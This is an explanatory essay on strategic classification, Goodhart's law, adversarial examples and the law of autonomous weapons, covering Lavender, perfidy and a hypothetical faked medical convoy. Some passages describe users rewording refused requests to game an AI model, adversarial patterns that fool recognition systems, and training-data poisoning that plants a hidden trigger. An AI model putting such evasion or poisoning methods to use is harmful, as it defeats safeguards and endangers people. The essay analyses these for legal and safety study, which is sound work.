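Miller and colleagues show that whether people game a classifier depends on how much effort it takes to change each feature, as well as on whether the features cause the status. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam can get people to study if studying is the easiest way to raise the mark. Their main result is that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as finding out which features cause which.

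Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, identify conditions under which people's efforts to pass a classifier make them qualified to pass. A bank might predict repayment from income, which affects whether people can repay, and from education, which in the paper's example is only correlated with repayment. If the bank uses education, some applicants will work towards qualifications that don't improve their ability to repay. If it uses only income and sets a demanding cutoff, doubtful applicants have to raise their incomes until they really can repay. The paper proves that such a rule can reach zero error after people adapt, and that the error stays at zero if they become willing to make even more effort. The proof assumes that enough effort can turn every doubtful case into a clear one, and that people value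 passing enough to make that effort.

Nobody can change their date of birth, so any way that someone under the limit finds to pass an age check is gaming. People can change some other statuses. A soldier who drops his weapon and surrenders changes his status along with his appearance. When an AI model refuses a request, the user may drop the harmful part and ask for something safe, which is an improvement, or reword the same request, which is gaming.

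Even where improvement is possible, people may have little reason to choose it. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models banks and borrowers who copy whatever works for others like them. Unqualified borrowers can fake being qualified at a low cost or improve at a higher one, and qualified borrowers can apply as they are or pay to look even better. Moderate banks accept fakers, while strict banks accept only qualified borrowers who have paid to look better.

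In this model, a strict regime can sustain itself. Once all the banks are strict, qualified borrowers pay the extra cost because a loan is worth more than that. Unqualified borrowers fail whatever they do, so they fake because it costs less. A bank that became moderate would then gain no qualified customers and would start lending to fakers. With fewer banks, the simulations more often ended in states that were bad for borrowers, though this effect sometimes reversed. Such states could persist even when moderate banks could detect every fake, because a bank surrounded by strict ones then earns the same whether it is moderate or strict and has no incentive to relax its standards.

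### What secrecy does to accuracy

Hardt and colleagues doubted that keeping a classifier's rule secret would stop people from adapting to it, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the results. In Germany, for example, volunteers pooled their data to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people have to guess a classifier's rule. It defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. If the price is positive, secrecy makes the classifier less accurate.

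The original worked example, in which raising a score by one point costs everyone 0.1, shows how this can happen. Suppose the designer sets the cutoff at 70, expecting qualified people to raise their scores by up to ten points to reach it, but keeps it secret, and everyone guesses 65. People with true scores from 60 to 64 raise them to 65 and fail. Those from 65 to 69 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. If the cutoff had been published, all of these people would have raised their scores to 70 and passed, and nobody unqualified would have passed.

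If the secret cutoff were 60 instead, and everyone still guessed 65, only people from 55 to 59 would fake their way in. That is half as many as under a published cutoff of 60, so the price of opacity here is negative. Ghalme and colleagues also found negative prices in some of their experiments. In this example, the published cutoff of 70 is still better than either secret one, because it makes no errors.

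They also show that secrecy must do harm if the number of people whose results differ between secrecy and openness is more than twice the total number of errors the published rule makes. For each of these people, one of the two results is right and the other wrong. Openness can't be wrong about more of them than the published rule's total errors, which is less than half the group, so secrecy must be wrong about more than half. The more accurate the published rule, the more easily this condition holds.

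In experiments with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues had people learn about a classifier's secret rule from the results of those they knew. Secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

### Goodhart's law and adversarial examples

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, comes from financial policy. Hardt and colleagues quote it as "If a measure becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure." The worked case shows how a measure deteriorates when one person starts at each whole score and the published cutoff is 60. Everyone who changes their score stops at the cutoff, because going further would be a waste. Eleven people now have a score of exactly 60, but only one of them is qualified.

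With a cutoff of 70, and if faking is equally hard for everyone, eleven people have a score of exactly 70, with true scores from 60 to 70. The score is just as poor a measure of how good they are, but all eleven are qualified, so passing them is correct. Goodhart's law therefore holds for the measure, but it doesn't imply that every decision based on the measure must fail. A designer who expects people to adapt can sometimes keep the decisions accurate, provided faking isn't too easy. A measure can also remain good after it becomes a goal if people respond by improving, as when students respond to an exam by learning the subject.

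An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, often in a way that would not mislead a person. In a typical case, slight changes to a photograph's pixels make a model mislabel it, though it looks the same to a person. Some alterations also work on physical objects, including patterns designed to mislead weapons.

Rosenfeld treats adversarial examples as a narrow special case of strategic behaviour, because an adversary wants the classifier to be wrong, while a loan applicant wants approval, which is the right decision if the applicant is creditworthy. In the usual mathematical models, adversaries use all of a fixed budget to do as much damage as they can, whereas strategic applicants change as little as possible, and only if they need to. A designer who treats every applicant as an adversary may therefore prepare for much larger changes than most people would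 make.

Adversarial examples also show that designers can badly misjudge how much effort it takes to change a classifier's output. A designer may assume that making a face look ten years older takes a lot of effort because a person would be hard to fool, but it takes far less if a small change to the image has the same effect on the model. In the worked case, reducing the effort in this way for fakers alone was enough to make accurate classification impossible at any cutoff.

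### Assumptions that fail in practice

Rosenfeld lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard model, and researchers have spent much of the past decade relaxing them. Several fail in ordinary use.

| Assumption | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| Everyone faces the same cost, and the designer knows it | Costs differ between people and fall when somebody publishes or sells a method |
| Everyone knows the rule | People guess from experience and from what others tell them |
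| People work out the best response | Some misjudge the rule, and some don't bother |
| Each person acts alone | People share methods, and compete when places are limited |
| Each person responds once | People try again, as children did with some platforms' age checks |
| People can respond only by changing their features | They can also stay away, for instance when applying isn't worth the cost |
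| The designer learns from people who haven't adapted | Records from a system already in use include people who have |

The model's predictions depend on how far people can move, so the assumption about costs is especially important. Rosenfeld reports that when every person can have a completely different cost function, learning a good rule is impossible in the worst case. Costs also change in response to the rule. When universities began to select by test scores, they created a demand for preparation courses, and the price of a course became part of the cost of a higher score. A designer who measured the cost of faking before publishing a rule could find it much lower a year later.

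In a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) notes that most work still assumes people know the rule exactly, and that no model of partial knowledge has become standard. She also cites research in several disciplines showing that people do adapt to decision rules. The evidence that people adapt is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much they adapt. The model is more useful for showing which way errors will move when the cutoff or the effort or money needed to adapt changes than for predicting how many errors there will be.

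### Whether there has to be an adversary

Engineers often call anyone who gets round a classifier an adversary, a word that fits a spammer but not the qualified person who raises a score from 60 to 70 because the designer moved the cutoff. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" can also carry a moral judgement, usually from the operator's point of view, and cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule classifies them.

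A sign can also lose its value when nobody is trying to deceive. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a "gaming problem" in tests for sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. Researchers testing animals for sentience look for behavioural signs, such as nursing an injury. In a language model, the corresponding signs might be descriptions of pain or pleas not to be switched off. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of people expressing their feelings, so a model can reproduce these signs whether or not it feels anything.

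A language model can show the features used to test for machine sentience even if neither it nor its makers intend to deceive anyone. It learns these features from text, most of which people wrote for one another without such a test in mind. The features were in place before anyone applied the test, whereas in the standard model of strategic classification, people change their features because of the rule.

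Mimicry in biology does not require intention. In an example from *Notes on signaling theory*, a bird judges from a butterfly's wing markings whether it is poisonous. A harmless species can evolve the same markings because birds leave the lookalikes alone. *deception as mimicry* argues that deception in general is a form of mimicry, and that it may occur even in plants or bacteria. The harmless butterfly's markings spread because they fool birds, but a language model's expressions of feeling could arise just from learning to predict text, so even this broader sense of deception may not apply to them. It would fit better if a company trained a model to seem sentient because users preferred that.

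In each of these cases, the sign fails because it is too easy to show without having the property. A system trained on human writing can produce a sentence about being in pain as easily as one about the weather. The remedy depends on whether the faking is intentional. A fine can deter a loan applicant who weighs the penalty for faking against the gain, but it wouldn't deter a language model that had merely learned how people write. For the model, researchers would have to look for signs it couldn't have picked up from its training text.

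## Recognising combatants

The law of war divides people into categories that are fairly clear on paper, but people in different categories often look and behave alike.

### Whom soldiers may attack

Soldiers may in principle attack two groups. Article 36 describes them as members of a state's armed forces, known as combatants, and members of organised armed groups whose continuing function is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

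Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he steals them for personal gain, but if he does it to help the other side, he is taking part in hostilities and soldiers may attack him until he stops. The theft might look the same to an observer in either case.

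Soldiers can seldom be certain of someone's status, and states disagree about how sure they need to be. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares several national standards. Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France requires "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith, and rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks the certainty needed depends on what the attack would gain and what a mistake would cost. Anyone who sets a classifier's threshold has to turn a phrase like "reasonable certainty" into a number, which a soldier applying the same standard doesn't have to do. Read literally, the Norwegian standard would allow a threshold at which nearly half of all attacks could hit something protected.

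### What a target profile catches

The two landmines described earlier show how a weapon's target profile relates to its purpose. The anti-personnel mine is triggered by more than 10 kilograms and the anti-vehicle mine by more than 150, so anything that fits the anti-vehicle profile also fits the anti-personnel one.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 draws two overlapping circles, one for the things that match a weapon's target profile and one for the things its designer meant it to hit. The weapon works as intended where the circles overlap. Things that match the profile but were not intended targets are false alarms, such as a farmer who treads on an anti-personnel mine. Intended targets that do not match it are missed cases, such as an enemy vehicle too light to trigger an anti-vehicle mine. The circles may almost coincide for a weapon that recognises the sound of particular enemy ships. A narrow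 profile risks missing targets whose sensor data don't quite fit, while a crude one needs stricter control over where soldiers use the weapon.

An anti-personnel mine detects only pressure, so no setting of its pressure plate would make it detonate under all combatants and no one else. Raising the threshold from 10 kilograms to 50 would spare most small children but not farmers, who weigh about as much as soldiers.

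A weapon with more sensors could have exceptions in its profile. Moyes considers one that attacks vehicles with a certain heat signature and shape unless it also detects a medical emblem. The exception is a second profile, with errors of its own. The weapon would strike an ambulance whose emblem was covered in mud, and would spare an ammunition lorry that displayed one.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a person can almost always intervene. There may be exceptions. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that armed forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though only in a few conflicts and not widely.

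### Signature strikes

In a "signature strike", a drone crew attacks a group of unidentified men because they show characteristics associated with militants. The United States used this method in Pakistan and Yemen.

People take part in every signature strike, but Article 36 argues that the method has problems an automated one would share. The signatures don't correspond closely enough to the legal categories, and the evidence that particular men showed them may be weak. For example, carrying a gun doesn't make someone a lawful target, even when considered alongside data about their clothing, gestures and location. Where many civilians own rifles, carrying one may hardly be evidence at all.

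The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The administration used this rule to count casualties, not to choose targets, but Moyes points out that it comes close to a targeting rule. If officials accept age and sex as evidence of status after a strike, somebody may propose accepting them beforehand. However, under the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, as Sari notes, being a military-aged male is not by itself a sufficient basis for attack.

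The reported counting rule would also make it hard to find out how accurate the signatures were, because a strike that killed the wrong men would be recorded as a success. Anyone who used those records to estimate the error rate, or to train a classifier, would be treating the rule's assumption as a finding.

*Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University, reported that fear of drone strikes had led some civilians in the Pakistani region of North Waziristan to avoid gathering in groups, including at funerals and meetings of elders, in case a drone operator mistook them for militants. Militants also adapted. In 2013, Associated Press reporters in Timbuktu, Mali, found a document left behind by al-Qaeda fighters with 22 tips for avoiding drones, many of them methods of concealment.

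Such changes can make a signature less accurate even if civilians never imitate fighters. If fighters avoid the signature more successfully than civilians do, civilians make up a larger share of the people who still fit it, as in the earlier example of people who hide from a classifier.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli-Palestinian news sites, that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza. His main sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, told him that Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

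Abraham took examples of possible inputs from a book in which an Israeli intelligence commander describes how to build a similar system. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

According to the officers, the military approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. If the same was true of all 37,000, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. The number of people wrongly marked as lawful targets could have been much higher, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and not everyone affiliated with it was a fighter. One source said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

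The officers said that a person often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be an error. This check would catch the error if a woman was using a militant's old phone, but not if her brother was. It used one proxy, sex, to correct another, and did not establish whether a man on the list was a fighter.

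The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition.

Later that month, the Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described using machine learning during the 2021 fighting in Gaza to find unknown members of Hamas based on known ones, and emphasised that people made the decisions. This is good evidence that the military had used methods like those Abraham described, though it doesn't confirm the 10% error rate or the 20-second checks. Public knowledge of such systems still relies heavily on press reports. In 2026, Sari could only describe what Habsora, a related Israeli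 system that suggests targets, "is reported" to do.

War can also give civilians the features associated with militants. One officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time during a war, because they lose them or give them to friends and relatives. Hundreds of thousands of people had to leave their homes, many repeatedly. In peacetime, frequent changes of phone and address might be fair evidence that someone is hiding, but they would be much weaker evidence in a displaced population, even if nobody was trying to mislead Lavender.

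According to reports, a person authorised each strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. But Sari observes that systems which advise on targets can reduce the operator's role to confirming their recommendations. A twenty-second review would leave the operator little time to do more than that.

### The ICRC's case against weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Its legal argument runs as follows:

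1. An autonomous weapon acts on a general profile, so its user doesn't choose the particular target, time or place of a strike.
2. The law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they can't delegate that judgement to a machine.
3. The user therefore has to judge, before activation, whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.
4. This is possible only if the legal status of whatever matches the profile is likely to stay the same until the strike.
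5. A person's status can change within seconds, and often depends on intentions and context that a general profile can't capture.
6. It is therefore difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

The ICRC supports the requirement of stable status by comparing an enemy submarine with a civilian truck that an army has borrowed. The submarine is military by nature and remains so, and a weapon that recognises its sonar signature and shape is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for it. The truck is a lawful target only while the army is using it. A weapon designed to strike such trucks could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing families.

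People's status changes even more readily. Suppose each soldier in an area has a 2% chance per hour (an invented figure) of surrendering or suffering a disabling wound. A particular soldier's chance of being *hors de combat* is then 2% after one hour and 18% after ten. A weapon might also be more likely to find the wounded than the unhurt, who can take cover.

Artillery shells can't recognise a surrender either, and the law doesn't ban them. The ICRC answers that someone who fires at a specific target at a specific time can assess who is there, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to assess everyone it might encounter. This difference can be small. A gunner shelling a distant trench may know very little about the soldiers in it, and if an autonomous weapon is active for only a minute, the status of the people it might encounter has little time to change.

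The ICRC adds that the law forbids "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A swarm of weapons that could not recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could keep attacking a unit until nobody was left. Whether this was unlawful would depend on the circumstances and how the army used the weapons.

The argument is about risk, so it doesn't show that every autonomous weapon strike on a person would be unlawful. The ICRC compares a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which many states adopted after seeing how indiscriminately mines kill. It thinks a ban on these autonomous weapons would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed them.

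### Surrender and incapacity

The law doesn't prescribe a single gesture of surrender. Some states, including Belgium and France, take a white flag to mean surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, take it to mean a wish to negotiate. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a weapon and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers might lie still, wave their arms in pain or move towards the enemy for help. A weapon set to hold fire whenever it detected raised hands would miss many of these people, and combatants could exploit it by feigning surrender.

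In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow says he thinks it could be ethical to use autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender if the enemy would have only a brief opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. He expects weapons with long flights or a high degree of autonomy to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender. On this view, the same recognition software might be acceptable in a missile that lands within seconds but not in a drone that searches for hours.

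Whether a soldier is *hors de combat* can also depend on the attacker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks in the desert that meets a platoon of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have rifles but no weapon that can damage a tank and no radio to call for help. They argue that the soldiers are *hors de combat* relative to the tanks because the soldiers are powerless to affect the fight. If infantry were travelling with the tanks, the same soldiers could shoot the infantry and would be lawful targets.

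They apply this to an autonomous drone that passes over a well-armed enemy company on its way to another target. If the company can't harm the drone or anyone else, the drone arguably may not attack it. If the drone is protecting soldiers on the ground nearby, it may attack. The company would look the same from the air in both cases, since the difference is where the drone's own side has put its troops.

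This reading of the law would protect many more soldiers than armies usually do. An obvious objection is that an army may lawfully attack a train carrying troops to the front even if nobody on board can fight back yet. Umbrello and Wood concede they have no direct reply but point out that the accepted rules are also hard to reconcile with one another. For example, a soldier knocked unconscious in battle is protected, while one asleep in his barracks is not. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about their tank example.

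Their practical conclusion requires only the weaker claim that status sometimes depends on what each side can do to the other. If so, no fixed test of the enemy's appearance will work for every weapon and mission, and commanders need to be able to change how a weapon treats enemy soldiers as the situation changes. For example, while an army is still fighting to capture a city, even outmatched enemy fighters may be able to kill civilians. Once the army controls the city, many more of the enemy fighters may be in its power.

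Article 41 protects people who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, as well as those the attacker does recognise. A soldier who has clearly surrendered therefore doesn't lose his protection because a weapon's software failed to detect his surrender. But Umbrello and Wood add that attacking him is a war crime only if the attacker knew his status. If no person was watching, it could be hard to show that anyone knew.

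### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

Soldiers make mistakes about status too, and some kill people they know are protected. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect its own life, it can wait when a soldier might shoot first. Arkin cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

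Waiting to be shot at could help a machine identify fighters as well as limit its use of force. A robot that fired only at people who were shooting at it would spare most of the wounded and almost everyone who surrendered, and being shot at is better evidence of direct participation than any profile based on appearance. Such a robot would also be much less useful to an army, which usually wants to strike first. A weapon that searches for people and dives on whoever matches its profile loses the advantage of waiting, even if it doesn't act out of fear.

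Article 36 calls Arkin's proposal an "imaginary techno-fix", meaning that it relies on future technology and treats the application of law as a calculation. Removing fear doesn't enable a machine to tell whether a thief is stealing weapons for money or for the enemy, but frightened soldiers can't see a thief's motive either. Surveys of soldiers' attitudes are evidence that people behave badly, but they don't show that a machine would classify people more accurately in the same situation.

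In *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that automated targeting can make strikes more precise and that robots can reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every target. Evidence that machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers would support the American position but wouldn't settle the legal disagreement with the ICRC described earlier.

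### When someone has to verify the target

Sari challenges the ICRC's claim that users must complete their legal assessment before activating a weapon. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding which legal category the target belongs to, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one already assessed.

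He argues that the duty concerns the particular target, so users can't fulfil it by deciding in advance that a whole category is lawful. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't show that the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. When a weapon selects its own target, there is no particular target to verify at activation, so the duty must continue afterwards, with the operator and the machine each carrying out part of it.

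Sari illustrates the division with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and choose the signals that identify them. The weapon then determines whether a particular signal belongs to such a radar. This is fairly simple because the signal it detects also defines the category. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon abandons the attack.

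He models his other example on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with software that recognises targets from images. He imagines such a weapon searching for mobile air-defence systems and artillery whose positions nobody knows in advance. It would classify objects by "learned proxy features", so its reliability would depend on how well those features matched the legal category. It would also have to follow a target from detection to strike, and might have to choose among several targets.

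According to Sari, the view that only people may make legal assessments leads to a dilemma. If people have to complete every part of verification before activation, no weapon that selects its own target could be lawful, which even the ICRC doesn't believe. If some such weapons are lawful, a machine may carry out at least part of the assessment. He thinks the law leaves this open, and that a machine could in some circumstances carry out the whole assessment if it could verify targets with the necessary certainty.

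The ICRC might reply that a commander can sometimes verify every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will strike. If the only radars in an area belong to the enemy, for example, any radar the weapon strikes is a lawful target. Sari would presumably answer that the commander's information could be out of date by the time of the strike, and that the duty to verify continues until the attack.

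His position still places limits on machines. Other things being equal, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target would require people to take part if they could verify it with greater confidence than the machine. But he would allow an army to leave them out if the military disadvantage of the delay far outweighed the added protection. The attacker also has to consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which can't be done properly until there is a particular target. The weapon could send its information to a person, which would slow the attack, or make the judgement itself, which few experts think current AI can do. It could also call off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, but that would greatly limit its use.

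Sari's argument is strongest against the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments. It is weaker against the ICRC's concern about weapons that target people, because both of his detailed examples involve weapons that attack equipment. A radar's signal can be almost enough to identify it, but no comparable signal shows that a civilian is taking part in hostilities or that a soldier has surrendered. Even if Sari is right about the law, a weapon that targets people could be lawful only if it could recognise these things reliably, and the ICRC's examples give reason to doubt that it could.

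At a UN weapons conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, states gave an expert group until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but postponed deciding whether it would be binding; the United States favoured voluntary norms (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

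## Faking protected status in war

A weapon that holds fire when it detects a surrender or a red cross will also hold fire when an enemy fakes one. Soldiers faced this problem long before such weapons existed. The law of war deals with it by banning some deceptions and allowing the rest.

### Perfidy and ruses

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, formally the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act falls under the ban if it meets four conditions:

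1. It invites an adversary's confidence.
2. It is meant to make him believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect somebody else.
3. Whoever invites the confidence intends to betray it.
4. The betrayal kills, injures or captures an adversary.

A soldier who raises a white flag, waits for enemy soldiers to capture him, and then shoots them meets all four conditions of the ban on perfidy. If he surrendered sincerely and grabbed a rifle a minute later, he would lose his protection but would not violate the ban, because he did not intend to betray anyone when he raised the flag. Pretending to be badly wounded and crawling away after dark would not violate it either, because nobody would be harmed. Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the Protocol, dispute how much harm the ban requires.

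A ruse misleads the enemy without inviting trust in legal protection. The Protocol's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A soldier under a camouflage net hopes to go unnoticed, not to make the enemy feel obliged to spare him. Ruses can also involve mimicry, as when a dummy tank imitates a real one. Other articles forbid some deceptions that aren't perfidy.

| Deception | Does it invite trust in legal protection? | Treatment under the Protocol |
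|---|---|---|
| Soldiers hide a gun under netting or set up a dummy tank | No | Lawful ruse |
| Soldiers feign surrender and shoot their captors | Yes | Prohibited perfidy |
| Soldiers paint a red cross on an ammunition store | Yes | Article 38 forbids it, even if it fools nobody |
| Soldiers attack in enemy uniforms | No, the enemy takes them for comrades | Article 39 forbids it |
| Soldiers dress as civilians to escape | Yes | Not prohibited perfidy unless they use the disguise to kill, injure or capture |

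### Why the law bans only some deception

Signs of protection work only while people believe them. Suppose a soldier thinks that a share *s* of white flags are false, and that being ambushed is nine times as bad as shooting someone who is really surrendering. If shooting a person who is really surrendering counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 9*s* from holding fire and 1 − *s* from shooting, so holding fire is better only if *s* is below one in ten. Each false flag pushes *s* toward that limit, and most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the deception.

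Camouflage doesn't have this effect. An enemy who has mistaken a gun for a bush will look more closely at bushes, but the safety of wounded soldiers doesn't depend on whether he trusts bushes.

This calculation may tempt soldiers to ignore a surrender, but they must honour a genuine one however many false ones they have seen, because one side's breach doesn't release the other from its duties. A soldier loses almost nothing by raising a white flag, so the flag fails the condition that people who fake a sign should lose more than they gain. The ban on perfidy is meant to correct this by punishing people who fake such signs.

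### The false medical convoy

*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars White, Kwik and Velenczei and published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes a hypothetical army that fakes protected status to deceive a machine. A surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move as a medical evacuation would, and have digital signatures that match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends not attacking it. Another system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification and holds fire.

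Minutes later the vehicles, which have nobody on board, release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). The defenders are unprepared, and some are killed or wounded.

Two of the convoy's three signals, its codes and register entries, are conventional signs. The third, its way of moving, is merely correlated with medical work. Three signals would protect well against accidents. If each went wrong one time in twenty, independently of the others, all three would go wrong together only once in 8,000 times. But the errors aren't independent when one enemy is faking all the signals.

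White and colleagues define "AI-to-AI perfidy" as faking a sign of protection to make an opposing system hold back as the law requires, then exploiting that restraint to harm people. They limit the definition to deliberate deception by the people who design or operate the attacking system. If the drones had destroyed only uncrewed equipment, the case would not meet the definition.

Most of Article 37's conditions are easy to apply to the convoy, since its designers intended the betrayal and the betrayal hurt people. The rest is harder to apply because no person looked at the convoy and believed it was medical.

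### Whether a machine can be led to believe

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, preferred to read "adversary" in Article 37 to mean a human being. On this view nobody can fool a machine, because it only executes its programming. The reading fits the article's words, since confidence and belief are states of mind. A lawyer could add that because perfidy can be a war crime, courts have reason to interpret the ban on it narrowly, as they do with other criminal prohibitions. The reading also separates perfidy from ordinary electronic warfare, in which armies lawfully feed false signals to each other's sensors.

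Kwik thought the case for perfidy would be easier to make, however, if an officer had read the system's recommendation and called off a strike, because the convoy would then have deceived a person. Oddly, the same deception could therefore be perfidy against an army that kept an officer involved but not against one that had automated the whole decision.

By 2026 Kwik had joined White and Velenczei in defending a functional reading, under which a system relies on a sign if the sign makes it withhold an attack it would otherwise have carried out. They argue that the ban on perfidy exists to keep signs of protection reliable, and that a false sign makes them less reliable whether a person or a machine reads it. They also point out that a pilot already commits perfidy by transmitting protected signals to get past an air defence system and bomb people.

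The argument from purpose is a good reason for the law to cover the convoy, but Article 37 still uses the word "believe". It may be better to treat the machine as an extension of its user, an approach Kwik considered in 2024. Suppose an officer sets a gate to open for ambulances and goes to bed, and enemy soldiers drive through using a stolen ambulance's transponder. They have abused the officer's trust even though he was asleep. Likewise, the commander who set a weapon to spare medical convoys trusted the enemy not to fake one.

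Article 38 forbids misusing a recognised emblem or signal whether or not anyone believes it, so the choice of reading matters more when the deception contains no such sign. White and colleagues imagine a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but that the enemy's software classifies as a medical convoy. They would count this as perfidy if the sender designed the transmission to have that effect and then exploited it.

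An intention to abuse the law can be hard to establish. Suppose soldiers wear a pattern that stops an enemy weapon from firing at them. The pattern resembles camouflage if the weapon's software fails to detect them at all, but it resembles a false emblem if the software labels them as ICRC staff. Kwik notes that the soldiers may be unable to tell which has happened, since they see only that the weapon doesn't fire. He thinks intention is easier to show when they deliberately produced a protected label. A state could also say that its system had learned the trick by itself, and investigators might need access to the system to test that claim.

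### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues argue that legally allowing deceptions like the convoy would create a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army's systems respected signs of protection, the more an enemy could gain by faking them. Armies would then be tempted to make their systems discount the signs, and real medical convoys would lose protection.

Enemies can exploit machines even though machines don't panic or feel sympathy. If a system applies a rule consistently, an enemy can probe it and learn what makes it hold fire. An army can also copy a successful technique to every vehicle in a fleet, whereas perfidy by soldiers needs people willing to carry it out.

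The paradox arises because the sign and the status don't always match. The law requires an army to spare medical convoys, not everything that transmits a medical code. A system that could tell real convoys from false ones would comply better and be harder to exploit. But whether a convoy is medical depends on what its vehicles carry and what their operators plan to do, which a distant sensor has to infer from signs. Better detection can reduce the conflict but probably can't eliminate it.

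The defenders in the scenario could also have held their fire while tracking the convoy and taking cover. The enemy would then have gained less by faking protected status, though taking these precautions for every ambulance would require time and attention.

The ban on perfidy reduces the incentive to ignore signs only if it reduces how many of them are false, which in the white flag calculation means lowering *s*. It may well do so among states that generally obey the law, because a system for faking medical signals needs engineers, a budget and usually a legal review. It does much less to deter an enemy that expects to escape blame. Counting the convoy as perfidy would therefore weaken the paradox without resolving it. A sign can also survive some abuse, since armies still take prisoners even though soldiers have abused white flags.

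### Patterns that make a weapon misread what it sees

An enemy can also mislead a recognition system without copying any sign that a person would know. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) 3D-printed a turtle as an adversarial example. People saw a turtle, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with about 90% certainty from many angles. Other researchers have made clothing patterns that stop a camera's software from detecting the wearer.

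An enemy might also tamper with a model's training data. Kwik compares this to secretly altering a squad's training so that the soldiers always rush into rooms with red carpets. They would perform normally until they came to such a room, so their commander would have no reason for suspicion. Military systems may be especially vulnerable, because good images of military equipment are scarce and developers may turn to outside data or labellers.

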